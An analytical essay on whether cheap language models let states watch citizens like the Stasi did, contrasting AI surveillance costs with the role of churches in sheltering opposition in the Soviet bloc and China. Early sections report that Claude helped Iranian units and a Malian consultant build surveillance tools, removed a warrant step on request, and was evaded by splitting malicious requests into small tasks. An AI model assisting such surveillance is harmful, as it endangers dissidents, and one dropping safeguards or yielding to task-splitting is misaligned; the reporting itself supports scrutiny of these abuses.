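In Iran, AI was replacing the engineers who build surveillance systems as well as the analysts who use them. Two units used 16 accounts to work on the same case-management system, called "Arman". Each person's file contained their identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, as well as a tab labelled "action". One unit, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, used Claude to build a new interface for Arman and to analyse 155,216 tweets. The analysis singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude mainly for programming.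 Its products included a browser extension, disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users. The units shared no code or staff, yet both asked Claude to solve the same problems with Arman.

All this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, observing its own customers, and it describes its examples as the most notable cases, not typical ones. Anthropic inferred who the users were from their requests, accounts and disclosures. It has high confidence that the Iranian units had links to paramilitary and domestic security bodies, moderate confidence that the news-monitoring operation was a contractor, and low confidence that the user who targeted people in Syria was a contractor.

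Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) raise similar concerns in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of their commentary, they stress that Anthropic saw only what it could detect over a short period, and that its report does not show that the spying led to physical attacks. They also suspect that other AI companies face similar operations but publish no comparable reports. The cases are good evidence that officials and contractors use language models for this work, but they provide little evidence of how common the practice is or how many people it has harmed.

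### Why banning accounts did not stop Mali's platform

The most ambitious system in Anthropic's report is Lakana 360, built for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise speakers who change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people to the national biometric register. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. At the user's request, Claude removed the step that required a warrant for those dossiers.

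The builder was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali's capital, who used Claude for most of the engineering. The Stasi's telephone-tapping department had about 1,000 employees, but most of them operated its system rather than building it. The Malian service presumably still needs people to run its own system and read the dossiers.

Lakana 360 kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. Claude had helped write the software, but the dossiers come from a local model stored on the service's own computers. That model sends no requests to an outside company, so no company can see what it is doing or cut it off. The ban ended Claude's help with repairs and new features, but the consultant could use another model for those.

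Bans can do more when they come early. Anthropic caught the vendor that was sorting social media users while the vendor's platform was still a pilot, and saw no sign that the later stages had reached real targets. Anthropic also shares identifying details with other companies and the authorities where it considers this appropriate. But Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so a state may not need the best model.

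Refusals have a similar weakness, because much surveillance software looks like ordinary programming. Claude rejected the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with many of their tools. It also refused nine of another Iranian user's ten openly malicious requests, but that user had more success after splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks.

### The cost of reading what everyone says

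The earlier labour calculation looks very different with a language model. It now rests on these assumptions:

- The country has 16 million people.
- Each person speaks 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.
- Reading a million tokens costs $0.10.

The population then produces about 336 billion tokens a day, or 123 trillion a year, and a model could read a year's worth for about $12 million. That is roughly $130 for each of the Stasi's 91,000 employees. At 150 words a minute, each person's daily speech would last about 1 hour and 47 minutes. Listening to all of it would take more than five million people working 160 hours a month, a third of the population.

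The assumed price is not especially low. OpenAI charged $0.05 per million tokens of input when it launched GPT-5 nano in August 2025. At that price, the annual cost would be about $6 million. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The fall can be much steeper on a single test. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. At the 13-fold rate, the same quality of reading would have cost less than half a million dollars a year by August 2026. That is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching test scores, not of skimming conversations.

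These figures leave out collection, which would cost far more. The population would produce about 10 billion hours of speech a year, and transcribing it would cost about $100 million even at an illustrative price of one cent an hour. The state would also need networks, storage and microphones close to everyone. To find a hidden group, the model would have to compare conversations, so it might have to read much of the text several times. Ten readings would cost $120 million at the original price.

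Even so, reading would no longer be the main constraint for a state that already collected its citizens' messages and calls. In 2024 Pei still thought the Chinese system's biggest limitation was that it watched known threats and could not foresee unknown ones. Cheap automated reading could ease that limitation if the software can recognise threats in what it reads, but the cost figures do not show that it can.

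### What still takes people

People still have to make the arrests. Police robots in China may identify suspicious behaviour but may not detain anyone, according to Weber, who quotes a police maxim that calls for "digital assistants, not digital deciders". Officers also still do most of the interrogations and visits to people on watchlists, and they have to be nearby to do so. The cameras need staff too. Pei points out that China is dusty and that facial recognition fails when nobody cleans the lens. He thought that a rise in potential threats from 1 to 2 percent of the population could overwhelm the system.

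Software can impose some punishments without an officer. It can block a train ticket or a payment, and it could stop a connected car from starting. Weber raises the possibility of a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes a dissident to the police station. Blocking tickets and payments is more like the old party-state's power over jobs and housing than like an arrest. It can make life very difficult for a person, but a determined group can still meet within walking distance.

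Human networks are also harder to copy than software. Pei argues in China Leadership Monitor that other governments can buy China's equipment but cannot import the Communist Party's hold over ordinary people, without which they would struggle to recruit so many informers. Mali can therefore acquire something like the Stasi's telephone-tapping department without acquiring its network of informers.

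The rest matters because informers learn things that people never say near a device. An informer in a parish or a strike committee may notice whom the others trust, who is losing heart and who would take over if the leader were arrested. Members can also leave their phones at home and talk in a garden, which leaves a language model with nothing to read, though it might still detect that several phones stayed at home on the same evening.

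## False alarms, evasion and falsified data in automated monitoring

A state that can read everyone's conversations still has to decide which people to investigate. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that no machine can do this well enough to give a ruler secure control. A system that predicts disloyalty gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score above which the police investigate. A high threshold misses opponents, while a low one catches more of them but also leads the police to harass more harmless people, who may then turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the "autocrat's calibration dilemma".

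A better model raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer dissidents, but someone still has to decide which error to tolerate more. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect these errors to remain politically damaging because dissidents are rare, people adapt to surveillance and officials distort the data.

### Ten threats among a million people

In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right about 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it flags about ten threats and 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Most of the flags are false because the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait the police are looking for, is so low.

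The numbers for East Germany would have been similar. The Stasi counted about 2,500 active members of opposition groups in 1989, or one in 6,400 inhabitants. A test this accurate would have found nearly all of them and wrongly flagged about 160,000 other people as threats.

However, the police don't have to stop after one test. They could run a second check on everyone the first one flagged, then a third on whoever remained. If each check were 99 percent accurate and its mistakes had nothing to do with the others', the list would shrink very quickly:

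| Number of checks | Real threats still on the list | Innocent people still on the list |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 |

Real checks would do worse because they make some of the same mistakes. A strike organiser's cousin who phones him every week may look suspicious in call records, location data and messages. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 innocent people look like dissidents in everything the state records, while the other 9,000 were flagged by chance. A second check would leave about 1,090 innocent people and a third about 1,000. After that, rereading the same files would help little, and the police would need new information, perhaps from an informer or an interview.

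Cheap AI review still considerably weakens Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument that if people have to verify the alerts, the alerts pile up and the speed of automation is lost. At the prices assumed earlier, a language model could read a year of one person's speech for about 77 cents, and that of all 10,000 flagged people for less than $8,000. If this cut the list to about 1,000 people and an officer spent ten hours on each, the work would occupy about five officers for a year.

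A large secret police force could check everyone flagged even without the AI review. Spending ten hours on each of 10,000 people would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 52 officers. At East Germany's staffing level, a population of one million had about 5,600 secret police employees. At Poland's level, it had fewer than 700, and the checks would have taken all of them nearly a month. The backlog would return if the system rescanned the population every month and made new mistakes. But by Minxin Pei's estimate, China already keeps about 1 percent of its people on blacklists, the same share that this test would flag.

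The police also rarely need to search a whole population. If they test 10,000 contacts of known dissidents, of whom 100 are active opponents, the same test flags 99 opponents and 99 innocent people, so half the alerts are correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect than when it must find unknown people among millions. The rarity of opponents therefore protects unknown sympathisers better than it protects independent institutions such as parishes and unions, which are hard to hide.

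Some rulers don't mind punishing the innocent. The authorities in Xinjiang detained up to one in thirteen Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, so they can't have been very worried about false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that arbitrary punishment teaches people that obedience won't keep them safe, which gives them less reason to obey. A government with enough prisons and willing guards may still be able to rule this way for a long time.

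### Puns, masks and officials with targets to meet

The argument that people adapt to surveillance is stronger. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the police treat a word, a route or a contact as a sign of disloyalty, people learn to avoid it, so a model trained on last year's behaviour becomes less accurate.

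In September 2025, microphones at a parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that a user of the Chinese messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about immortality, which appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. Chinese users try to get around such filters with puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the forbidden ones, which is partly why human censors still decide the ambiguous cases. Law advises Chinese dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the censors can't collect their coded language as training data.

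Language models will probably make wordplay less useful, since they can often work out a new pun from its context. Codes also make it harder for organisations to recruit, because outsiders cannot understand them. Hong Kong's protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to stop cameras from identifying them. Those methods can work for a crowd on one afternoon, but they would be much harder to use for a congregation that meets at the same address every week.

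Officials distort the data to serve their own interests. The Chinese government judges local officials partly by whether they prevent protests and petitions, so they have good reason to hide any that occur. When the leadership calls for vigilance instead, they may exaggerate threats to look diligent. Surveillance companies also have an incentive to overstate how reliable their systems are. Anastasopoulos and Lian worry that AI will make bad information look like objective data, which leaders may then trust too much.

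AI could also reduce this problem, though. In August 1989 Erich Mielke had to ask his district chiefs whether an uprising was coming, and one of them wrongly reassured him. A minister with direct access to messages from every district would depend less on what subordinates chose to report. But someone local often still enters the data, as officials did in Xinjiang, and the minister's own staff may also be reluctant to pass on bad news.

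### China's health codes and the blank-paper protests

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main Chinese example is the Health Code, a phone-based system that China used during the Covid pandemic. It gave each person a colour, usually green, yellow or red, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people received a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

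In 2022, after a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling there to protest. The episode damaged public trust in the codes, and it is good evidence that officials will falsify data when it suits them. But it does little to support the calibration dilemma, because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop. A government with a list of a church's members could use the same method to keep them at home on the day of a service.

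The codes were part of a wider set of restrictions that provoked open protest that autumn. In October, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without forbidden words. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, a surveillance system designed to identify individuals worked poorly when so many people acted on a shared grievance. On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, but it also detained or pressured some of the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tight control and sudden relaxation "threshold whiplash".

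The protesters may therefore have helped win a major concession from a government that was watching them closely. Economic and administrative strain also pushed Beijing to change course, so it is hard to say how much the protests contributed. The protests also needed no lasting organisation, which limits what we can learn from them about churches or unions.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because protests that surveillance prevented don't become famous. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) instead compares Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of unrest across the country since the early 2010s. Local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. So despite its errors, the technology worked on average, at least against the kind of unrest the researchers could count.

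### Iran's headscarf cameras and the killings of January 2026

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish Iranian, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over the headscarf rules. Mass protests followed. The government responded by installing AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it.

Besides the cameras, the system included compulsory SIM card registration and state powers to intercept communications, according to *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Sato, 2026), a report by the UN's special rapporteur. Intelligence agencies reportedly collected follower lists and account activity from social media in bulk. In June 2025, authorities in several cities also made public employees install state-linked surveillance apps.

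None of this prevented the uprising that began on 28 December 2025. It started over the economy and spread to all 31 provinces, and protesters were soon demanding fundamental change. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and the killing escalated shortly afterwards as millions of people took to the streets. The near-total shutdown lasted about three weeks. It hid the violence and made it harder for protesters to coordinate, but it presumably also prevented the security services from collecting much of their usual data.

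Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Other counts are lower:

- The government announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces.
- The Iranian rights group HRANA had confirmed 7,015 deaths by 15 February, including 6,508 protesters and 214 members of the security forces. It was still reviewing another 11,744.
- Estimates above 30,000 come mainly from doctors and unnamed officials.

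Even if HRANA confirmed every case under review, its total would be about 18,800. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) gave no precise estimate in March, citing the scale of the killing, the internet blackout and Iran's refusal to let investigators in. In September the mission concluded that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). A toll of at least 7,000 is therefore well supported, and 30,000 is possible but unproven.

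Iran's headscarf cameras were not designed to predict an uprising, so their failure to prevent one is weak evidence of how well a predictive system would work. Iran is stronger evidence that extensive surveillance alone does not stop millions of people from acting together. It also shows that a regime can survive such an uprising if its forces are willing to shoot.

### What fear hides from the ruler

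Even an honest official with perfect software would have trouble measuring support for a government that people are afraid to criticise. Anastasopoulos and Lian draw on the economist Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification, in which people protect themselves by hiding their real views and so mislead everyone else, including the ruler.

Suppose 60 percent of the population opposes the government and one opponent in twenty dares to admit it. The ruler then hears criticism from 3 percent. He would hear the same amount if only 30 percent were opposed and one in ten spoke up. From public statements alone, he can't tell whether discontent is falling or fear is rising. If people suddenly become less afraid, a government that looked popular can face large protests, as each group that joins makes it safer for the next.

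Rulers know about this problem. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, notes that authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read, because they want to know what the public thinks without the public learning it too.

The same fear affects the data AI learns from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Farrell, Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese social media platform Weibo and a Chinese company's model that scores posts for political sensitivity. Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. This makes sense, since people in a crisis may post things that were too dangerous to say before, and the model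 has seen few examples of them.

Adding more censored data barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts about similar subjects from Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved it significantly. Law is more doubtful about this remedy because people in China use different slang and codes from those on Western platforms. Both views can be right if foreign data reduces the problem without removing it.

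This finding also suggests that large language models may suffer less from the problem than the systems China's censors used before, since they learn from text written all over the world. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang, 2023) even argues that autocracies have the advantage in AI, because they can take valuable data from democracies, while democracies absorb data tainted by repression. An audit described in Fortune (2026) measured this taint by giving several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably when asked in the country's main language than when asked in English. A model with this bias might overestimate a government's popularity, but it could still recognise an insult to the president.

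### Can behaviour reveal what people won't say?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari disagrees. In Farrell's summary, he argues that autocracies will collect vast amounts of data on what people do as well as what they say, and use machine learning to discover what they want and manipulate it. Concentrating information in one place, which handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, could then become an advantage. Farrell thinks this is badly wrong because the data will be poor, but his best evidence, Yang's experiment, concerns social media posts. It doesn't test what a state could learn from phone locations, payments or private conversations.

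Behaviour is harder to fake than praise for the leader. People can applaud at a rally and then spend every evening with dissidents, and their phones may record both. A tapped phone may also reveal what someone would say to a sister but not to a party member.

Behaviour is often ambiguous. Someone who goes to church every week may oppose the government, believe in God or like the choir. Training a specialised model to recognise disloyalty from behaviour requires examples of people whose views the police already know. Many of these people will be dissidents who spoke openly or got caught, and dissidents who stayed hidden may behave quite differently. A general language model can classify people without such examples, but the police would still need some way to check its answers.

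People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments benefit from exaggerating what AI can see, because people then censor themselves even when nobody is listening. The more people believe the exaggeration, the less the state learns, because they become careful at home as well as in public. A government could keep its methods secret to hear more candid conversations, but it would then frighten fewer people. Exaggeration may therefore suit a ruler who mainly wants silence, but not one who needs warning of the next uprising.

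## Churches as places to meet

Churches were probably the easiest independent institutions for the police to find, because their buildings and service times were public. But they also had advantages that other groups lacked or had to arrange in secret. Worship was one of the few lawful reasons for a crowd to gather without the party arranging it. Parishes had rooms, and often had money from collections to employ people independently of the state. Many churches had superiors or partners in the West who could publicise an arrest. Sermons also let people hear about lies, courage and human dignity without attending a political meeting.

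Almost every church in the Soviet bloc had some of these advantages, but only a few gave much shelter to an opposition.

### Why some churches sheltered opponents

| Church | Legal buildings | Who chose the clergy | Use to an opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic, Poland | Many | Mostly the Church, after 1956 | Lectures, aid, political sermons |
| Protestant, East Germany | Many | Parishes and regional churches | Peace, environmental and human rights groups |
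| Catholic, Lithuania | Some | The Church, under heavy state interference | Petitions, reports of persecution |
| Greek Catholic, Ukraine | None from 1946 to 1989 | Secret bishops | Little beyond its own members |
| Orthodox, Russia and Romania | Many | Church leaders whom the state vetted | Very little |

The Orthodox churches had thousands of legal buildings, but a lawful reason to gather was not enough to keep them independent. In 1965 two Moscow priests, Gleb Yakunin and Nikolai Eshliman, protested in open letters that state officials were running the Church's affairs. The patriarch suspended them the following year. In Romania, Father Gheorghe Calciu preached to students against official atheism in 1978. His superiors removed him from his teaching post, and the state then imprisoned him. Contacts abroad did not help much either when the state chose who had them. The Russian Orthodox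 Church joined the World Council of Churches in 1961, and its delegates regularly defended Soviet policy there.

The Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, which uses eastern rites but recognises the pope, survived for 43 years without legal status or legal buildings. Soviet police arrested its bishops in 1945, and in March 1946 a synod held under police control dissolved it into the Russian Orthodox Church. Many priests complied. Others went to labour camps, or took ordinary jobs and said Mass in flats and forests. Bishops secretly ordained successors, and in late 1989 the authorities allowed the church's parishes to register. But during its years underground the church could not safely let strangers in, which an opposition has to do to grow.

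State funding of churches mattered mainly because it gave the government power over the clergy. In Czechoslovakia the state paid the clergy, and no priest could work without a state licence. Václav Malý, a priest who had signed Charter 77, lost his licence in 1979 and became a boiler stoker. Polish priests lived largely on what parishioners gave them, so the government could not put pressure on them by withholding salaries.

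The power to appoint and remove clergy seems to have mattered most. In 1953 the Polish government claimed the right to approve church appointments. The head of the Polish Church, Cardinal Stefan Wyszyński, rejected this, and the government confined him until 1956. After his release, the government settled for a limited right to object to candidates. A bishop could then leave a troublesome priest in his parish, and the police had to deal with him themselves.

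A link to Rome did not guarantee this independence. Hungary's Catholic bishops also answered to the pope, but in 1982 they barred Father György Bulányi from celebrating Mass in public. Some of his followers refused military service.

In Lithuania, ordinary priests were able to stay independent even though the state tightly controlled their superiors. Soviet officials kept two bishops away from their dioceses for decades and limited admissions to the only seminary. But parish priests, nuns and lay Catholics collected about 17,000 signatures for a petition on religious freedom. From 1972 they also sent reports of searches, trials and dismissals to the *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania*, a secret journal that appeared until 1989. Parishes were a good source because each priest already knew whose child had been mocked at school for going to church.

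These comparisons cannot prove that control of appointments was decisive. Poland was almost entirely Catholic, and many Poles regarded the Church as part of being Polish. In an interview with Catholic Online, the historian Peter Raina attributed the Church's survival to these deep roots and to Wyszyński's leadership. The government may have given way on appointments because the Church was already too popular to break, in which case the Church was independent partly because it was strong.

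### The Environmental Library and the Leipzig peace prayers

East Germany's Protestant churches were in a weaker position than the Polish Church, and they bargained with the state. They had accepted the formula "church within socialism", which meant they would not act as an opposition. On 6 March 1978 their leaders met Erich Honecker, the party leader, and obtained permission for new buildings, some broadcasting time and better access to prisoners. Unlike most public meetings, religious events on church premises needed no police permit. Peace, environmental and human rights groups began meeting in parish rooms to use this exemption, although many of their members were not religious.

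The bargain gave church leaders something to lose. Officials regularly pressed bishops to discipline the groups, and some bishops tried. But pastors and parish councils had considerable say over the use of their own rooms, so pressure on the bishops did not always affect the groups that met there.

One such basement belonged to the Zion parish in East Berlin, where activists opened the Environmental Library in 1986. Visitors could read about pollution, which the state treated as a secret, and the staff printed a newsletter marked for internal church use. The Stasi raided the library on the night of 24–25 November 1987, hoping to catch the staff printing *Grenzfall*, an illegal opposition paper without the church label. The officers arrived at the wrong moment and found the church newsletter on the press instead, but they still seized the duplicating machines and detained several people.

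Supporters held vigils at the church, West German television reported on them, and the state released the prisoners within days. The raid made the library famous and encouraged groups in other towns to copy it. But the Stasi recovered quickly. In January 1988 it arrested a number of leading dissidents in Berlin, and several of them left for the West under pressure. Better surveillance might have told the officers what was being printed that night, but raiding a church in front of Western cameras would still have been embarrassing.

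From 1982, the St Nicholas Church in Leipzig held prayers for peace every Monday at five o'clock. At times only a handful of people came. Local groups took turns preparing the prayers, which gave them a place to speak about conscription, pollution or arrests.

Attendance at the prayers rose in early 1988, when the pastor, Christian Führer, invited people who had applied to leave the country. These applicants often lost their jobs and friends while they waited, and hundreds began to come. Many activists wanted to reform East Germany and had little in common with people who wanted to leave it, which caused trouble inside the church. In August 1988 the local church superintendent, Friedrich Magirius, took control of the prayers away from the activist groups. They protested and spoke outside the church instead, and by the following spring they were again helping to run the prayers. In March 1989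 several hundred people tried to march from the church into the city centre. From May the police blocked nearby streets on Mondays, but people kept coming.

The Stasi had informers in the groups and could photograph anyone at the door, but the meetings did not depend on secrecy. The prayers worked because everyone in Leipzig could know when and where they took place, so nobody had to send invitations that could be intercepted. This public knowledge also allowed the marches of autumn 1989 to start from the prayers. Police using a language model would learn little new about a regular public event, although they could now use cameras to identify the people who attended.

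### How Polish police recruited priests

The Polish secret police kept a file on every priest, and in the 1970s about 1,000 officials worked only on watching the Church, according to Daily Compass' *Dossier* (2020). If Poland had about 20,000 priests, that was one official for every 20 priests, far closer attention than the rest of the population received.

The police could ask informers very detailed questions. The Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Polish institute publishes book showing police tracking of Wojtyla* describes a list of questions about Karol Wojtyła, the bishop who later became Pope John Paul II. Officers wanted to know how he shaved, what radio and typewriter he had, and who helped him maintain them. The last question was probably the most useful, since a repairman would have a reason to visit him.

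Wrona reports in *The Activities of the So-Called Patriot Priests and Catholics Collaborating with Communists* that police in the Lublin region used terror and discrediting material to recruit collaborators in the early 1950s. Elsewhere they offered favours. Father Jerzy Szlezak told the Los Angeles Times, in *Past of spying haunts Poland's church*, that the police had promised him a job if he stayed out of the seminary. After his ordination they told him not to read the bishop's letters to his congregation, but he refused.

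The party also tried openly to divide the clergy. In 1949 it set up an organisation for what became known as "Patriot Priests", who declared that they agreed with the bishops on faith but represented the Polish people in politics. *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration* (Nalepa and Pop-Eleches, 2019) describes a plan to win over about 1,000 priests, roughly a tenth of the clergy. Recruiters looked for priests who had quarrelled with their bishops, and approached survivors of Nazi camps, who they thought would be grateful to the communists. One of the organisation's magazines advised priests to mention the six-year plan, respect for collective property and the fight against the Colorado beetle in their sermons.

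The Vatican excommunicated two of the Patriot Priests' leaders and then a magazine's entire editorial board. The priests started a new magazine under another title, and the Vatican excommunicated its editors too. When a third title appeared, the Vatican did nothing. The Polish bishops, who had to live with the government, were more cautious. After the political thaw of 1956 gave them back control over staffing, they moved many Patriot Priests from important parishes to small ones nearby. Some refused to go, even when Wyszyński threatened to excommunicate them. In 1961 state officials still counted about 8 percent of the clergy as sympathetic to communism.

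Bishops could use this remedy only against priests whose loyalties they knew. About 10 percent of Polish clergy are thought to have informed for the police at some point, with higher rates in some dioceses in the 1980s. That figure is close to the planned share of Patriot Priests, but it covers a longer period and includes priests whom nobody suspected. *Tarnished Good Guys* (*America*, 2007) describes Poles' surprise, almost 18 years after communism ended, at how many priests had informed.

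### Where infiltration worked and what it changed

Nalepa and Pop-Eleches asked why the Patriot Priests did well in some regions and badly in others. Poland's borders moved west in 1945. The authorities expelled the Germans from the new western and northern territories, and Poles from elsewhere replaced them. Priests and parishioners there were often strangers to one another. The German bishops were also gone, and the Vatican refused to appoint Polish successors, so the government chose administrators itself.

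Nalepa and Pop-Eleches estimated the share of Patriot Priests in each of Poland's 49 provinces from historical accounts based on Radio Free Europe reports. They compared this with an index of how vulnerable the local church had been, which combined the share of migrants, the absence of a proper bishop and the number of years the area had belonged to an independent Poland. The share of Patriot Priests was about two standard deviations higher in the most vulnerable provinces. Industrial development and the old borders of the Prussian, Russian and Austrian empires explained much less.

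In seven opinion surveys from 1985 to 1989, churchgoers were generally more hostile to the regime than other people, but this difference was smaller in provinces that had had many Patriot Priests. The gap between heavily and lightly infiltrated provinces was about a third of a standard deviation, or 0.08 on a scale from 0 (full support for the opposition) to 1 (full support for the party). The effect is modest, but the surveys took place about 30 years after the campaign. Infiltration had no clear effect on attendance or on trust in the Church.

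The effect was concentrated among people born before 1950, who were old enough to have heard the Patriot Priests at their height. Among younger people it was small and statistically uncertain. Parish priests also seem to have had more influence than the bishops the government installed, which fits the Lithuanian experience. The published version of the study, *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (2022), confirms the main findings that vulnerable church organisations were easier to infiltrate and that infiltration weakened the Church's influence on the politics of frequent churchgoers.

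It is less clear that parishioners were unaware of the infiltration, which is how Nalepa and Pop-Eleches explain why attendance and trust held up. The Patriot Priests had their own magazines, and the pope excommunicated some of their leaders. People may have known that their priest was one of them and gone to Mass anyway because the village had no other church. The surveys asked about trust in the Catholic Church in general, so someone who distrusted the local priest could still give a favourable answer. The survey data also identify only each person's province, not their parish, and resettled provinces differed from the rest in many ways that are hard to measure.

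Even with these doubts, the study suggests that a parish can stay full and popular while it becomes less useful to an opposition.

### Cameras and donation records in China

China's Communist Party controls the country's official Protestant body, the Three-Self Patriotic Movement. Millions of Protestants worship outside it in unregistered "house churches", some of which used to rent large halls. Beijing's Zion Church, unrelated to the East Berlin parish, opened in 2007 and attracted up to 1,600 people each weekend to the third floor of a commercial building, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). The police obviously knew about it but mostly left it alone for a decade.

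In April 2018 the city authorities asked Zion to install 24 surveillance cameras for "security", according to Reuters' *For a house church in Beijing, CCTV cameras and eviction* (2018). The senior pastor, Jin Mingri (Ezra Jin), refused to have them in the sanctuary. Police and state security agents then began harassing members, according to Christian Today's *Why a Protestant church in Beijing is facing CCTV cameras and eviction*. On 9 September about 70 officers cleared the hall and tore down the signs.

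The demand for cameras suggests that the authorities would have tolerated the church for longer if they could have watched it from inside. A Stasi informer in the pews could report on the people he recognised, but police with a recording and a national database of faces could try to name everyone in the room each week and notice who had stopped coming.

Zion moved to small gatherings and online services. It shared its worship link publicly during the pandemic, and its morning devotions drew more than 10,000 people, according to Fu (2025), *Written Testimony Submitted for the Record*. Bob Fu runs ChinaAid, a Christian advocacy group in Texas that campaigns for these churches and supplies much of the detailed news about them.

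Churches that went online no longer needed a building, but they left records of their activity. Calvin, in *Laying Siege to Faith in the Digital Age*, points out that many house churches organised themselves through WeChat, which also handles payments. Their messages, donations and contacts were stored with one company that the state can compel to hand them over. He also argues that the online network turned the churches from a local problem for the authorities into a national one. City officials could shut a hall or cut off its electricity, but they could do little about a church with members all over the country.

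Human Rights Watch's *China* (2025) reported that police arrested nearly 30 Zion pastors and members in seven cities in October 2025. They were originally accused of "illegal use of information networks", which carries up to three years in prison. A month earlier, the government had banned clergy from sharing unauthorised religious content online.

ChinaAid's *China lifts bail restrictions on 4 Zion Church members; 8 remain detained* (2026) reports that the remaining defendants now face allegations of fraud or illegal business operations, based on church finances and religious training. Their supporters say prosecutors are treating voluntary offerings as fraud. These charges can be much more serious than the earlier ones. In 2025 a court in Shanxi province sentenced a leader of another unregistered church to 15 years in prison for fraud.

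Prosecutors took the Zion case to court in July 2026. According to church representatives, they asked for more investigation in October because the evidence was insufficient. Payment records can show who gave money to whom, but they do not prove that a gift was fraudulent. The eight were still in detention on 11 November, more than a year after the arrests.

The police hardly needed AI to find these people. They had known Jin for years, and strangers could join his services with a link. ChinaAid's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists facial recognition and big-data tracking among the new tools of repression against churches, but Zion's history is better evidence of a change in policy, because the government had tolerated the same visible congregation before breaking it up.

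The authorities have used more force against other churches. Yayang Church in Zhejiang province also refused cameras and would not fly the national flag in its sanctuary. ChinaAid's *Inside China's expanding campaign against independent Christian worship* reports that the authorities sent more than 1,000 police officers, with dogs and drones, in December 2025 and had demolished the main sanctuary by May 2026.

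In June 2026 at least 50 officials raided a service of Early Rain Covenant Church in Sichuan and detained more than 30 people, according to the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). In similar raids in the city of Yueyang, police made worshippers give fingerprints, blood samples and voice recordings. The authorities released most of the detainees in both places within two days, but presumably kept the samples and recordings. A voice recording could help software recognise the same person on a telephone line years later.

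### Who can still meet, and who will know

Chinese Christians still meet, and two months after the Zion arrests, ChinaAid's *Worship Continues Amidst Detention and Uncertainty* (2025) reported that the church was carrying on. But small groups are a poor substitute for a hall. A congregation of 1,600 that splits into groups of 20 needs 80 rooms and 80 hosts willing to take the risk. A curious stranger also can't easily walk into somebody's flat, as hundreds of would-be emigrants walked into St Nicholas in Leipzig.

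The law has also made small meetings more dangerous. Since January 2026 police have been able to detain people for 5 to 15 days for "illegal religious activities", and courts can impose longer sentences. According to ChinaAid's *House church leaders in eastern China sentenced to prison over 'illegal gatherings'*, three men in Fuyang received between 16 and 19 months for organising gatherings after the authorities had closed their church.

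Attendance is much harder to keep secret, and doing so is probably impossible in a building with cameras. In a private home, phones, chat groups and electronic donations can each identify the people who attend. Twenty neighbours who meet at a fixed time, leave their phones at home and give cash may still escape notice.

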